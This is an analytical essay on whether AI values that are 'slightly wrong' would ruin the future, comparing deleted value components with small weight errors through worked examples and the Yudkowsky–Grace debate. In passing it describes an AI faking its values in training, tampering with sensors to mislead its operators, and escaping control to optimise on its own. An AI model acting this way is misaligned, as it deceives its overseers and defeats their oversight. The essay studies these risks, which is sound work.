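# Deleting one component of human values versus changing their weights slightly

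## Value functions and the ways they can be slightly wrong

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the agent that shapes it has values only slightly different from the right ones. It comes up mostly in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where people worry about a system powerful enough to get exactly what it aims at. The name and the standard illustration come from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which describes a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and spends eternity replaying one excellent experience.

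A mind that gets bored but cares about novelty 10 percent less than people do also has "almost" human values, but few people would expect it to create the same future as a mind that never gets bored. People in its future might hear their favourite songs a little too often, and otherwise live much as they would in the best future anyone could build. Whether that expectation is right, and why the two cases should differ, depends on what "slightly different" means. The terms needed to define it are easiest to learn from a small example.

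### A household budget

Suppose a family gives an agent, either a person or a program, $1,400 a month to divide among food, heating and outings. The family has a *value function*, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is. Food, heating and outings are its *components*, the things the family cares about. Each component has a *weight*, which sets how much it counts relative to the others.

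Let the score of each component be the square root of the dollars that go to it, since the first hundred dollars of food do more good than the ninth. Let the weights be 3 for food, 2 for heating and 1 for outings. The value of a month is then

3 × √food + 2 × √heating + 1 × √outings.

The best split is $900, $400 and $100, which gives a value of 3 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 140. At that split, the last dollar spent on each component adds about 0.05, so moving money between components can't increase the month's total value.

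*Optimisation* here means moving the money until no move raises the number any further. Errors matter because the budget is limited to $1,400, so each dollar for one component comes out of another. With unlimited money, the agent could buy plenty of everything, and a component it undervalued would lose little. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this situation, in which an agent improves a world with limited resources but its objective covers only some of the attributes that people care about. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible level there. If an agent with no interest in outings still had a dollar in the outings fund, it could raise its score by moving that dollar to food, so it would not have finished optimising.

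The *retained share* measures how much value is kept when an agent acts on a wrong value function. It is the true value of the outcome the agent chooses, divided by the true value of the best outcome available. If the family would score the agent's split at 70 and the best split at 140, the retained share is 70/140, or one half.

Dividing one value by another requires a meaningful zero. Adding a constant to every number in a utility function leaves all the preferences unchanged, so decision theorists usually allow it, but it would change every retained share. For the household, the natural zero is a month in which the agent buys nothing. For the long-run future, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the research group Forethought, sets zero at near-term extinction and measures value with gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain would be exactly as good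 as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it reaches at least 50 percent of the best feasible value, and "near-best" at 90 percent.

A *catastrophic change* to a value function leaves a retained share close to zero. Calculations that need a cut-off can use one half, though that is a strict standard because, according to Forethought, a future could fall below half and still be wonderful in absolute terms.

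### Three kinds of change

A *change*, which some writers call a "perturbation", is any difference between the true value function and the one the agent pursues. Three kinds matter most for the fragility debate.

A *deletion* removes one component and leaves the rest as they were. The household agent's values omit outings, so it divides everything between food and heating, in the right proportions. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), calls the result a "subset proxy", where a proxy is any stand-in for the true value function. Subset proxies are common because some things are hard to measure. For example, a department that wants good research counts publications, which leaves out how original the papers are.

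A *weight change* keeps every component but makes some count slightly more or less. For example, the agent gives outings a weight of 0.9 where the family would give them 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider family that includes this case. Its "tradeoff proxies" respond to all the components that people care about, always in the right direction, but may trade them off at different rates. In one example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. For some tradeoff proxy, the best plan is to give up satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as possible. This shows that getting the list of values right may not be enough. It doesn't show how much harm a 10 percent error does, because the definition of a tradeoff proxy puts no limit on how far the rates may move.

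A *definition error* changes what a component refers to but not its weight. The household agent gives food its full weight of 3, but by "food" it means calories, so it spends the $900 on cooking oil and sugar. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives an example on a larger scale. An AI might care about "free people getting what they want", count nearly all life forms as people, all equally, and build a paradise for nematodes. Neth's "correlated proxies" are similar, but there the agent pursues a different quantity that usually goes along with the right one. That correlation may hold in ordinary cases and fail at the extremes that hard optimisation reaches, which is called extremal Goodhart.

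We can use the household's value function to quantify each error. In the calorie case, suppose $900 of oil and sugar feeds the family about as well as $100 of ordinary groceries.

| The agent's error | Food | Heating | Outings | True value | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $400 | $100 | 140 | 100% |
| Outings weigh 10% less | $912 | $406 | $82 | 139.95 | 99.97% |
| Outings deleted | $969 | $431 | $0 | 134.9 | 96% |
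| "Food" means calories | $900 | $400 | $100 | 80 | 57% |
| Food deleted | $0 | $1,120 | $280 | 83.7 | 60% |

The score in the last row is too high, since a family with nothing to eat does not have 60 percent of a good month. The formula adds the scores, so enough heating can make up for a lack of anything else. Suppose instead that the family's rule multiplied the food score by the total of the other two. Then a month without food would be worth zero, however warm the house. Food would be an *essential component*, one without which an outcome is worth nothing, however much there is of the others. Outings would still be dispensable, since heating alone keeps the total of the other two scores above zero.

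Deleting a component can be ruinous or merely annoying. The component's weight does not determine which, and much depends on how the value function combines its components. Neth considers a case with two components, happiness and beauty, where true value is their sum and resources limit how much of both the world can have. An agent that pursues happiness alone reaches a true value of about 4.25, which is 64 percent of the best available value of about 6.64. If the world had started at a value of 4, the agent would have improved it.

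Whether a change to a value function is small depends on how it is measured. People call a deletion small because it removes one item from a long list, and a weight change small because a number moves a little. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of the whole value function. This is about the smallest possible edit to the text, and it produces the worst possible result, because the agent now works as hard as it can against everything people want. Measured by the weights, though, the change is enormous, because every weight has flipped sign. The note adds that "usually small changes have small effects". Where losses rise smoothly from the best point, like the sides of a bowl, changing the parameters slightly shifts the chosen outcome slightly and loses little value.

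### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Value is fragile" can mean at least three things:

1. Some single deletion is catastrophic.
2. Most small changes are catastrophic.
3. Most outcomes that are optimal for a slightly wrong value function are worthless.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky explicitly claims that more than one possible "single blow", the deletion of one component, would destroy all value, and he grants that not every such blow would. One can accept this and still think that most small changes are harmless. Deleting food starves the family, but that doesn't show what happens when an agent cares slightly too little about outings. A long list of ruinous deletions wouldn't help much to settle the effect of small changes, since every item on it would still be a deletion.

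A claim about most slight changes to a value function also differs from a claim about most of the outcomes that are optimal under the changed functions. Suppose there are a hundred slightly wrong value functions. Ninety-nine have shifted weights, and each of those has a single best outcome, which is good. The hundredth lacks an essential component, and a million outcomes tie for best under it, nearly all of them worthless. Then 99 percent of the changes do no harm, but almost every outcome that is optimal under one of the hundred functions is worthless. Conversely, if ninety-nine changes all lead to the same bad outcome and one harmless change leaves a thousand good outcomes tied for best, then most changes are catastrophic but most of the optimal outcomes are good.

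Ties make it hard to say whether a particular change is catastrophic, because the agent might pick any of the tied outcomes. Neth suggests judging the change by the worst of these outcomes, or assigning probabilities to the different routes an optimiser might take. Cross and colleagues are stricter and call a change catastrophic only if true value ends up below the chosen threshold whatever optimisation method the agent uses and whatever state the world starts in.

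In one model, researchers test an agent's value function against the human one, and the agent passes if the two rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. However strict the test, some value function passes it but would lead an agent optimising it to bring about the state that people rate lowest. Such a function can be made by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its worst point. The test almost never lands on the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it because nothing else scores as high.

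This theorem is about what is possible. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function is not particularly natural, and that the result leaves open how likely training is to produce anything like it. A claim about most slightly wrong value functions, rather than some, would require a view about which errors are likely, which their model deliberately omits. *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes an intermediate position, that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate value functions that would really end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. The note presents this as a belief that has yet to be worked out mathematically.

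Which of these claims is true matters because a common argument for pessimism about AI depends on it. The argument is that a sufficiently powerful system will optimise the world very hard, that its values will at best be nearly right, and that optimising hard for nearly right values leads to disaster. The last step holds only if most of the likely errors are catastrophic. If only some deletions are catastrophic, a developer can hope to check that nothing essential is missing and accept weights that are slightly off.

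In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty, and conclude that it would repeat the same "best" day for ever. They do not think this would really happen, since engineers skilled enough to load everything else would almost surely be able to stop the AI from acting before they had finished. They also distinguish deletions from weight changes, writing that loading some human values into an AI is not the same as loading all of them with a low "weighting". They conclude that barely missing the target is likely to be catastrophic, but the novelty example alone cannot support a claim about most near misses. Much of their support for this conclusion comes from the many ways an AI could misread "free people getting what they want". Those are mainly definition errors, which may or may not be as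 dangerous as a missing component.

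## The case that losing one component ruins the future

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would be dull instead of strange. He was responding to people who would happily hand the future to minds nothing like ours because such minds would find value in their own goals. He had no objection to a strange future, and his picture of success was a galactic civilisation whose members trade unimaginable goods and lead lives no human could understand. He used three thought experiments to show how little has to be lost for the future to become dull.

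### Three minds with one thing missing

A mind with every human value except boredom would replay one excellent experience until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach.

Yudkowsky leaves out the steps, but a small calculation can supply them. Suppose the future has room for a million experiences. The best possible experience scores 100, and a million different good ones average 90. Suppose also that people want novelty, so a repeat adds nothing for them. Their best future contains a million different experiences and is worth 90 million. A mind without boredom adds up the scores regardless of repetition, so it chooses the top experience a million times and counts 100 million. People would value that future at only 100, about one 900,000th of the value of their best future. This result depends heavily on repeats being worthless. If each repeat added 10 points, the future would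 retain about 11 percent of the value.

Deleting outings from the household budget caused a loss of only 4 percent, because outings were one good among several. Boredom, by contrast, determines how all the other goods add up, so a mind without it treats every one of them differently.

Another of Yudkowsky's minds keeps almost the whole specification of which feelings people most enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Yudkowsky calls the mind its own "experience machine", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would plug into a device that gave them any experience they liked. The mind ends up this way by saving resources, because a real discovery takes telescopes and years of failed attempts,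 while the feeling of discovery takes only the right mental activity. It also feels that it is meeting incredible new experiences, though its existence is repetitive.

Yudkowsky describes this as the loss of one dimension, and adds that a mind pursuing both the feelings and their real objects would create a good future. Contact with reality may be a single entry on a list of values, but removing it alters love, friendship and discovery all at once, so counting it as one dimension understates the loss. The mind also starts with only a specification of enjoyable feelings, which falls well short of almost all of human value.

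The converse case is an agent with every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. If it is, he thinks its universe might as well not exist.

Soares explains how an agent might end up there in a 2023 parable, which appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy abstract drives left over from its training. The shows have no audience. Even the AI isn't around to enjoy them, because that would not be the most efficient way to get more shows. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, but this variety benefits nobody. Soares's AI is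 further from human values than Yudkowsky's agent, so the parable doesn't describe a clean deletion. It does show that an agent doesn't have to dislike consciousness to leave it out, as long as it is indifferent to consciousness and has a more efficient way to get what it wants.

Each thought experiment assumes that the agent can get everything it still values without producing the thing it no longer values. If only conscious minds could make discoveries, an agent that wanted discoveries would have to create conscious minds, so deleting the value of experience might do much less harm.

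### How far the claim reaches

Yudkowsky claims that more than one "single blow" would destroy all value, which is true if just two would. He offers three candidates and hedges on consciousness. He doesn't say how many dimensions of value there are, so we can't infer from his claim what share of deletions would be ruinous, let alone what share of all changes.

Yudkowsky also warns, more loosely, of what happens if human values are "disturbed in the wrong dimension", or if someone touches them "too hard". The second phrase implies that a gentler touch would be safe, but he gives no example of one. The essay opens with the bolder claim that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. This is easiest to accept for a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that has inherited nothing and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips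 as possible. The essay's evidence on how detailed the inheritance has to be is its thought experiments, and in all of them something is missing entirely. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on 75 percent of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he doesn't attempt one.

Yudkowsky addresses the idea that a superintelligence would notice its values were wrong and rewrite them. An agent judges any rewrite by the values it has now, so a mind without boredom would see acquiring it as giving up perfect experiences for slightly worse ones. Once the value has gone, he writes, there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back". This is a good argument about deletions. A mind whose boredom is 10 percent too weak wouldn't want the missing 10 percent back either, but it would still want novelty and work to get it.

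In the comments under the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader questioned the word "fragile" by comparing two towers. Removing a beam from a tower that stands on four large ones does more damage than removing one from a tower with 25 small ones, but the reader thought this showed the importance of each beam more than the fragility of the tower. Another commenter pointed out that if the thesis is right, losing a single critical value is enough to ruin the future, even if many others survive. The same commenter wrote "Maybe, maybe not" about whether people have any such critical values.

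### How much the word "boredom" covers

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, another essay from January 2009, shows how many details of a sense of boredom have to be right before it does what people want, even though it sounds like a single component that is either present or missing.

Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with obeying the same laws of physics every day. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time should bore people, even if the pixel colours change slightly each round. Yudkowsky first suggests that an activity is old once it stops teaching you anything. He then exempts two kinds of repetition, because breathing teaches nothing and still shouldn't bore anyone. Some activities, such as cell division, are so basic that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Others, such as thinking, are so general that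 they leave an immense range of possibilities open, and they are closely connected to a person's identity or values. People should look for novelty between the very basic and the very general.

What counts as "the same thing" also depends on how closely you look. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that is never bored, because every game looks different. Then it gains access to its own code and sees itself run the same position evaluator and the same sorting algorithm in every game, which gives it a reason to regard all the games as one activity. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exclude some levels of introspection from boredom, as people exclude breathing. All this is a proposal for how boredom should work in the long run. He expects that people's actual boredom responds to cruder signals, such as predictability and perceived effort.

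An agent could therefore have the wrong kind of boredom, and Yudkowsky describes several possibilities as alien species. Aliens with no taste for novelty might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for ever, perhaps while nonsentient AIs search for a better game. Aliens with a narrower idea of sameness might be satisfied with a new shade of pixel, and humans would find most of their civilisation just as repetitive. Aliens more easily bored than people might look at one day in one human life and never bother with the rest. People would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic, since nobody there would play a game for long enough to get good at it. But if the two versions of boredom were "similar enough", he thinks each species might find the other's civilisation worth visiting and its art both new and good. These last aliens have a value close to the human one but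 not identical to it, and by human standards the result is fine.

Yudkowsky puts boredom, sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, though he calls making such lists a fool's errand. He writes that losing any one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future", a milder claim than the "null" in *Value is Fragile*. He also suggests that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these qualities. He doesn't argue for the ranking at length, but without consciousness nobody enjoys anything, and without sympathy an agent has no reason of its own to care whether anybody else does. He doesn't think intelligence automatically produces any of the three. According to *Rationality Reading Group*, a guide to his essays, most maximisers would treat the agents around them as complex systems to model or optimise, and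 would not feel what those agents feel.

An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether the post described the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the new Final Fantasy. If people already differ this much, an agent whose boredom is slightly weaker than average may still be within the human range. But a commenter on *Value is Fragile* argued that human moralities vary so much that a future built on a blend of them could still be horrifying, though better than a galaxy of paperclips.

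### Whether any capable agent would get bored anyway

Perhaps nobody needs to give an AI boredom, because a capable agent should develop it as a by-product of pursuing its other goals. An agent that never tries anything new will never find out that something better exists. But testing new options takes time the agent could spend using the best option it knows, so it has to trade off exploration against exploitation.

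In reply, Yudkowsky distinguishes between terminal values, which are things an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things it wants as a means to something else. Boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, but people now want novelty for itself, much as they still enjoy sex when they use birth control. An agent that explores only as a means to another goal will stop when exploring no longer serves that goal. *In Praise of Boredom* describes a paperclip maximiser that at first devotes a lot of resources to finding better ways of harvesting stars and making paperclips. As discoveries become rarer, it spends less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the most efficient method it has found so far.

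The agent has less reason to search for better methods as fewer batches of paperclips remain to be made. Suppose each search has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a method that is 1 percent better. With a million batches left, a search gains the agent 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10 batches on average, so it is worth doing if it uses fewer resources than making 10 batches would. With 10,000 batches left, the average gain is a tenth of a batch. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they, too, have less time left to use what they discover.

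Several LessWrong commenters doubted that an agent would explore for a while and then stop. Discussing Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), one argued that learning how to expand through the galaxy would inevitably take a very long time, because the experiments are so large. The calculation above gives this some support, since searching is more worthwhile when more of the future remains. Under *Value is Fragile*, another commenter suggested that a mind that explores forever might evolve more easily than one that eventually stops. A third thought that a dull universe was likely only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage, because an agent with competitors can't relentlessly optimise one thing. In the same comments, Yudkowsky put the chance of human-like boredom at "medium" for an evolved alien species and "low" for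 a paperclip maximiser, and a reader complained that he had given no supporting arguments.

The commenters give good reasons to expect a long period of exploration, and competition might change the outcome altogether. But exploration alone doesn't preserve the variety that boredom protects. An agent that explores in order to make more paperclips will vary its engineering, whereas people want variety in their lives. A mind that replays its favourite experience could spend a billion years looking for a better one while filling most of the universe with the current favourite. Yudkowsky's reply therefore succeeds against the idea that exploration makes a taste for novelty unnecessary. It has little bearing on an agent that wants novelty for its own sake, but slightly less than people do, because that agent has a reason to keep life varied even when exploring is no longer useful.

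### The phone number and the alien species

Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility of value with a phone number. In a 2011 passage quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he asks what happens if "one or more values are left out" of a list. He answers that his phone number has ten digits, but dialling nine of them correctly may not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to him.

The analogy reappears in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a 2013 summary of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI writes that a goal system that is 90 percent right does not deliver 90 percent of the value, and that eliminating any one of several dimensions of value would eliminate almost all value from the future. It gives the example of an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a "much lower"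 parameter setting for boredom. Such a species might devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

MIRI's general claim is about eliminating a dimension of value, but its example only lowers a parameter, and MIRI does not comment on the switch. The aliens still have some boredom. If their setting is close enough to zero, they may behave as though they had none, and then the example supports the claim. But MIRI does not say how low "much lower" is, and a species with a setting 10 percent below the human one might behave quite differently. The pixel colours also make the example less clear, because in *In Praise of Boredom* they belong to aliens with a different idea of what counts as the same, who might hate repetition, as they define it, as much as anyone does. MIRI says only that the species "might" spend "most" of its computing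 power this way, and a civilisation that size could do a lot with the rest.

The phone number example does show that getting 90 percent of a specification right doesn't guarantee any share of the value, because everything may depend on the part that is wrong. But it is a poor guide to small errors, because a wrong digit is equally bad however close it is to the right one. If the last digit should be 4, dialling 5 reaches the wrong person just as dialling 9 does. A weight that is close to the right one can preserve nearly all the value. The household agent that gave outings 0.9 of their proper weight lost only 0.03 percent. Map coordinates would be a better comparison for weights, because an error in the first digit can put you in another country, while an error in the last may put you across the street.

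The phone number analogy is also imperfect for deletions, because every digit is essential, while Yudkowsky claims that only some components of value are.

Later summaries use similarly broad wording. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry, defines fragility as the thesis that "losing even a small part of the rules" behind human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. In GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky describes what happens when you "mutate" an exact specification of worthwhile happiness. A mutation could be almost any change, but both sources give deletions as examples. Yudkowsky's leaves out the requirement for a conscious observer, and the Alignment Forum's is a future with every human value except novelty.

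MIRI concludes that building a good AI is "more like a satisficing threshold", a standard for being good enough, than a matter of successive 10 percent improvements. It favours *indirect normativity*, in which an AI works out what is right by studying how people make decisions and idealising that process, instead of following a list of good ideas. MIRI gives an example of a difference that may be harmless, in which two projects both do this correctly but one has researchers who are 20 percent nicer and kinder. It would still hope for results of about equal expected value.

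### The 2025 version

The AI without a preference for novelty, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, is another case of deletion. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the general lesson that creatures "missing at least one crucial desire" would still be likely to produce catastrophic outcomes once they could get exactly what they wanted and cut humans out of the decisions. If a crucial desire is one whose absence ruins the future, this lesson is true almost by definition, and the open question is which human desires are crucial.

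They also argue, without relying on phone numbers, that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice, because it could have many reasons for behaving well today. They imagine an AI with drives a little like curiosity and conservationism, which some people might take as a sign that it was becoming humane. As a superintelligence, it might pursue its strange version of curiosity without conscious experience, and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its tastes. Like the agent in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, this AI places no value on experience, but it also has odd values of its own, so a single deletion can't explain its failure.

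Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a full set of human values with a low "weighting" differs from a partial set because the full set would eventually take priority, once extra resources added almost nothing to the AI's other goals. This distinction makes sense only if a low weighting would do people some good. How much good depends on how low the weighting is, and they say that ruining all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Giving human values so small a share would be much more than a slight change in their weights.

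In a footnote, they deny that an AI's values must be so perfect that humanity should never try to build one. They consider it a "ridiculously doomed endeavor" to list every human desire and give each a permanent weight. But they think that people with enough understanding could eventually build an AI that is motivated to do what people mean, which would make the list unnecessary. This would avoid one difficulty, they write, which is getting all the crucial preferences into an AI "with exactly the right tradeoffs". That phrase suggests that small errors in the weights would matter, but the thought experiment it accompanies is still the one about an AI with no preference for novelty.

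## The case that small errors leave most of the value

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts that an AI with slightly wrong values would necessarily ruin the future. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), she pointed out that the usual illustrations involve a person who writes down what humans value and forgets an item, such as boredom or consciousness, so that the written values "entirely exclude something". Grace expected a machine that learned values from examples to get them wrong too, but guessed that its errors would destroy much less value.

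Grace also noticed an assumption in the illustrations that one AI suddenly takes over the world and keeps its original values forever, so nobody gets a chance to fix a mistake. She presented the post as being about her own confusions and didn't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

### Forgetting the nostrils

Grace thinks that forgetting to write "consciousness is good" is like forgetting the nostrils when describing a human face in words to someone who has never seen one. You would probably leave something out of such a description, and a face without nostrils would be horrifying.

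A machine learning system adjusts itself until its output resembles a large collection of photographs, rather than working from a description. Nearly all the photographs show nostrils, so training would soon correct a system that left them out. The errors that survive training tend to be subtler. Grace therefore expected a learned model's imperfect faces to look "very facelike" most of the time, and she hoped that a system trained on many examples of human flourishing would get similarly close. She thought even a written list might come close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it. The lists in the illustrations, by contrast, come from a writer who has spent perhaps an hour imagining how someone more ignorant might go wrong.

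Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, developed the analogy with noses. She showed eight portraits, not cherry-picked, from a website of computer-generated faces, and reported that almost none of the site's faces were blatantly abnormal, "let alone noseless". She wrote that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as an adult listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. In her view, Yudkowsky's examples show that value can't survive "having components of it moved to zero". She found "fragile" a strange word for this, since the harm from removing a component doesn't imply much about the effect of smaller changes.

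Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion without updating it for deep learning. This is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who had already argued in a 2008 essay that no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". He expected learned values to fail too, but because the AI would misunderstand the category rather than because someone had left an entry off a list.

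### How close is close enough?

Grace's 2022 essay also makes an argument that doesn't depend on faces. People would probably still disagree about values however long they thought about them, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on chance differences in how their thinking went. If an AI's values fell inside the human region, a future it controlled would probably be about as good as one that some other person controlled.

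That doesn't guarantee that most of the value survives. If you would find most other people's ideal futures nearly worthless, an AI within the human range could still lose nearly everything you care about. Grace acknowledges this but replies that anyone in that position has a more general problem than AI. Her argument also requires the AI to differ from people in roughly the ways they differ from each other. People vary a good deal in how much they like novelty, for example, but hardly any are indifferent to whether anyone is conscious.

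Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and the human values in its training *d*. If an AI can be safe with *d* above zero, proving that developers can't align it perfectly doesn't prove that disaster will follow. Developers need to know how large *d* is and how large it can safely be, and Grace says nobody knows the safe limit.

She has some reasons to expect a small *d*. People, like AI, may learn many of their values from examples. If so, differences between people's values come from a similar process and might be about the same size as *d*. Developers can also give an AI more data than any person gets, which should make *d* smaller. And the things she has seen AI learn so far, such as faces, look close to the real thing to her.

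Grace identifies two things that could make *d* larger. A finite set of examples never determines the right values exactly. More seriously, training might produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could then be "just about anything", and she accepts that *d* would probably be too large. Her argument covers AIs that try to learn human values and fall slightly short, but not AIs that fake them.

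She also says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, valued satisfaction "a smidgen more" relative to joy, or concluded from how rarely people change things that they want everything to stay as it is, and so crushed every attempt at improvement. Only the second example is purely a change in weights. The first is an error of definition. In the third, the AI has badly misread what people want, and the result could well be terrible, even though the mistake is easy to make.

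### The most face-like image

Nate Soares replied to Grace's analogy on Twitter, asking to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AIs can work out what a face is, but that if you ask one for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face.

The portraits Grace showed came from a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The *generator* produces images, and the *discriminator* scores how real they look. You can use the generator to make a convincing face, or you can search all possible images for the one the discriminator scores highest. When researchers ran similar searches on image-recognition networks, they often got noise and meaningless fine patterns that the networks responded to very strongly.

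A commenter on Grace's 2019 post had already suggested this as a test of her optimism. If the picture a system rates as most cat-like looks like a cat, perhaps the future a system rates as best would also be good.

Grace and Soares could both be right. Like the value function with a thin spike at its worst point, a discriminator could score almost every image sensibly and still give its top score to a patch of static, which only a search for the maximum would find. Grace's portraits are evidence about typical samples, while Soares's claim is about the maximum, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

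Several people objected that Soares had chosen the wrong test. One argued that "the faciest possible thing" would more naturally mean the most probable face. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and if you set them all to zero, their most likely value, you get a normal face. Another commenter replied that someone trying to write a good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which might be a single word, and that an AI trying to create a good future would be in the same position.

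A different reply was that hardly anyone uses image generators to find the picture the discriminator scores highest, unless they want something horrifying. Grace argued similarly in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, that if maximising doesn't give people what they want and another way of using the system does, they will presumably use the other way. Her interviewer suggested that this is fine while people can check the results, but that a system powerful enough to escape their control might start maximising on its own. Grace agreed that this would be concerning.

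The reply about ordinary use works well for pictures, because people already have plenty of good faces for a machine to imitate, but they have no examples of a civilisation far better than any that has existed. One of Soares's defenders argued that copying human examples won't take a system beyond human performance, and that developers who want more use methods such as reinforcement learning, which push a system towards high scores. A critic of Soares reported an intermediate case. In some planning systems built on *diffusion models*, which generate images or plans by gradually removing noise, developers can choose how much influence to give the discriminator, and more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

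Another commenter doubted that an agent would look for whatever most strongly triggers its own idea of the good. People who value friendship want real friends, not whatever would most strongly set off their friend-detecting instincts, and they would see a perfect trigger as a trick. This seems right about people, but whether it holds for an AI depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that compares a huge number of plans and carries out the one a learned model scores highest will tend to find that model's mistakes, even if it isn't looking for them.

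Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his view, also argued that people recognise faces almost perfectly, so they can tell when a generated face is wrong, but are much worse at recognising which worlds are good. The training data could contain outcomes that look wonderful to everyone who labels them but are awful, and the AI would learn the mistaken labels.

### Errors that are small everywhere

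In a 2022 reply to Grace's essay, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein agreed with her about one kind of small error. If the AI's value function differs from the true one by at most some small amount ε for every possible outcome, then even perfect optimisation does little harm.

The proof is short. Let U be the true value function and V the AI's. Let *b* be the outcome that is truly best, and let *c* be the one the AI chooses because V rates it highest. Then

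U(*c*) ≥ V(*c*) − ε ≥ V(*b*) − ε ≥ U(*b*) − 2ε.

If an AI's estimate of each outcome's value is off by at most ε, it may overrate its own choice by up to ε and underrate the best outcome by up to ε. Its choice can therefore be at most 2ε worse than the best outcome, and optimising harder can't push the loss above 2ε.

We can apply the theorem to the household agent that gives outings 0.9 of their proper weight. Its score for a budget is too low by 0.1 × √outings, which is at most 3.7 points, when all $1,400 goes to outings. The family can therefore lose at most twice that, or about 7.5 points out of 140. The actual loss was 0.05. For an agent that ignores food, the scores can be wrong by as much as 3 × √1,400, or about 112 points. Twice that is more than 140, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing all the value.

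Jenner and Treutlein don't expect AI systems to make this harmless kind of error. They worry about a value function that is nearly perfect in the simple situations people can judge and completely wrong in others. In their main example, taken from a report on getting AIs to reveal what they know, an AI tampers with every sensor so that its operators believe all is well. If people train a system by rewarding outcomes they approve of, it may learn to rate the tampering as highly as real success.

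Jenner and Treutlein thought Grace's examples of human disagreement missed this. People with different goals would nearly all object to the sensor tampering if they knew about it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the operators would approve of the tampered readings every time. They concluded that human values are "not fragile to ε-perturbations" but are fragile to the mistakes they expect, such as confusing how the world is with how people think it is. A slight change in weights wouldn't produce that kind of definition error.

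Their reply shows that Grace's case holds only if either an AI's values are close to human values on every outcome it could bring about, including outcomes unlike anything in its training, or the AI doesn't search hard enough to find the exceptions. Being close on average, or on the examples that developers test, isn't enough. Values with slightly wrong weights can be close on every outcome, but whether learned values are depends on what training leaves out.

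A generator that copies photographs of faces will include a nose, because every photograph has one. But a system that learns to score outcomes learns from the differences between good and bad ones, so it can miss a feature that never varies in its examples. If all the examples involve conscious people, none of them shows what is wrong with a world where nobody is conscious. The system might then give such a world a high score, leaving out consciousness in the way Grace thought learning would prevent. Boredom is less likely to be left out, because ordinary life contains plenty of examples of people getting sick of repetition.

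### Predicting success and verifying it

In the comments on Grace's 2019 post, the AI researcher John Wentworth objected that two sets of human values can look close to people but be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at learning what counts as similar. Simple mathematical rules for recognising images or speech would be fragile too, but trained systems do those tasks well.

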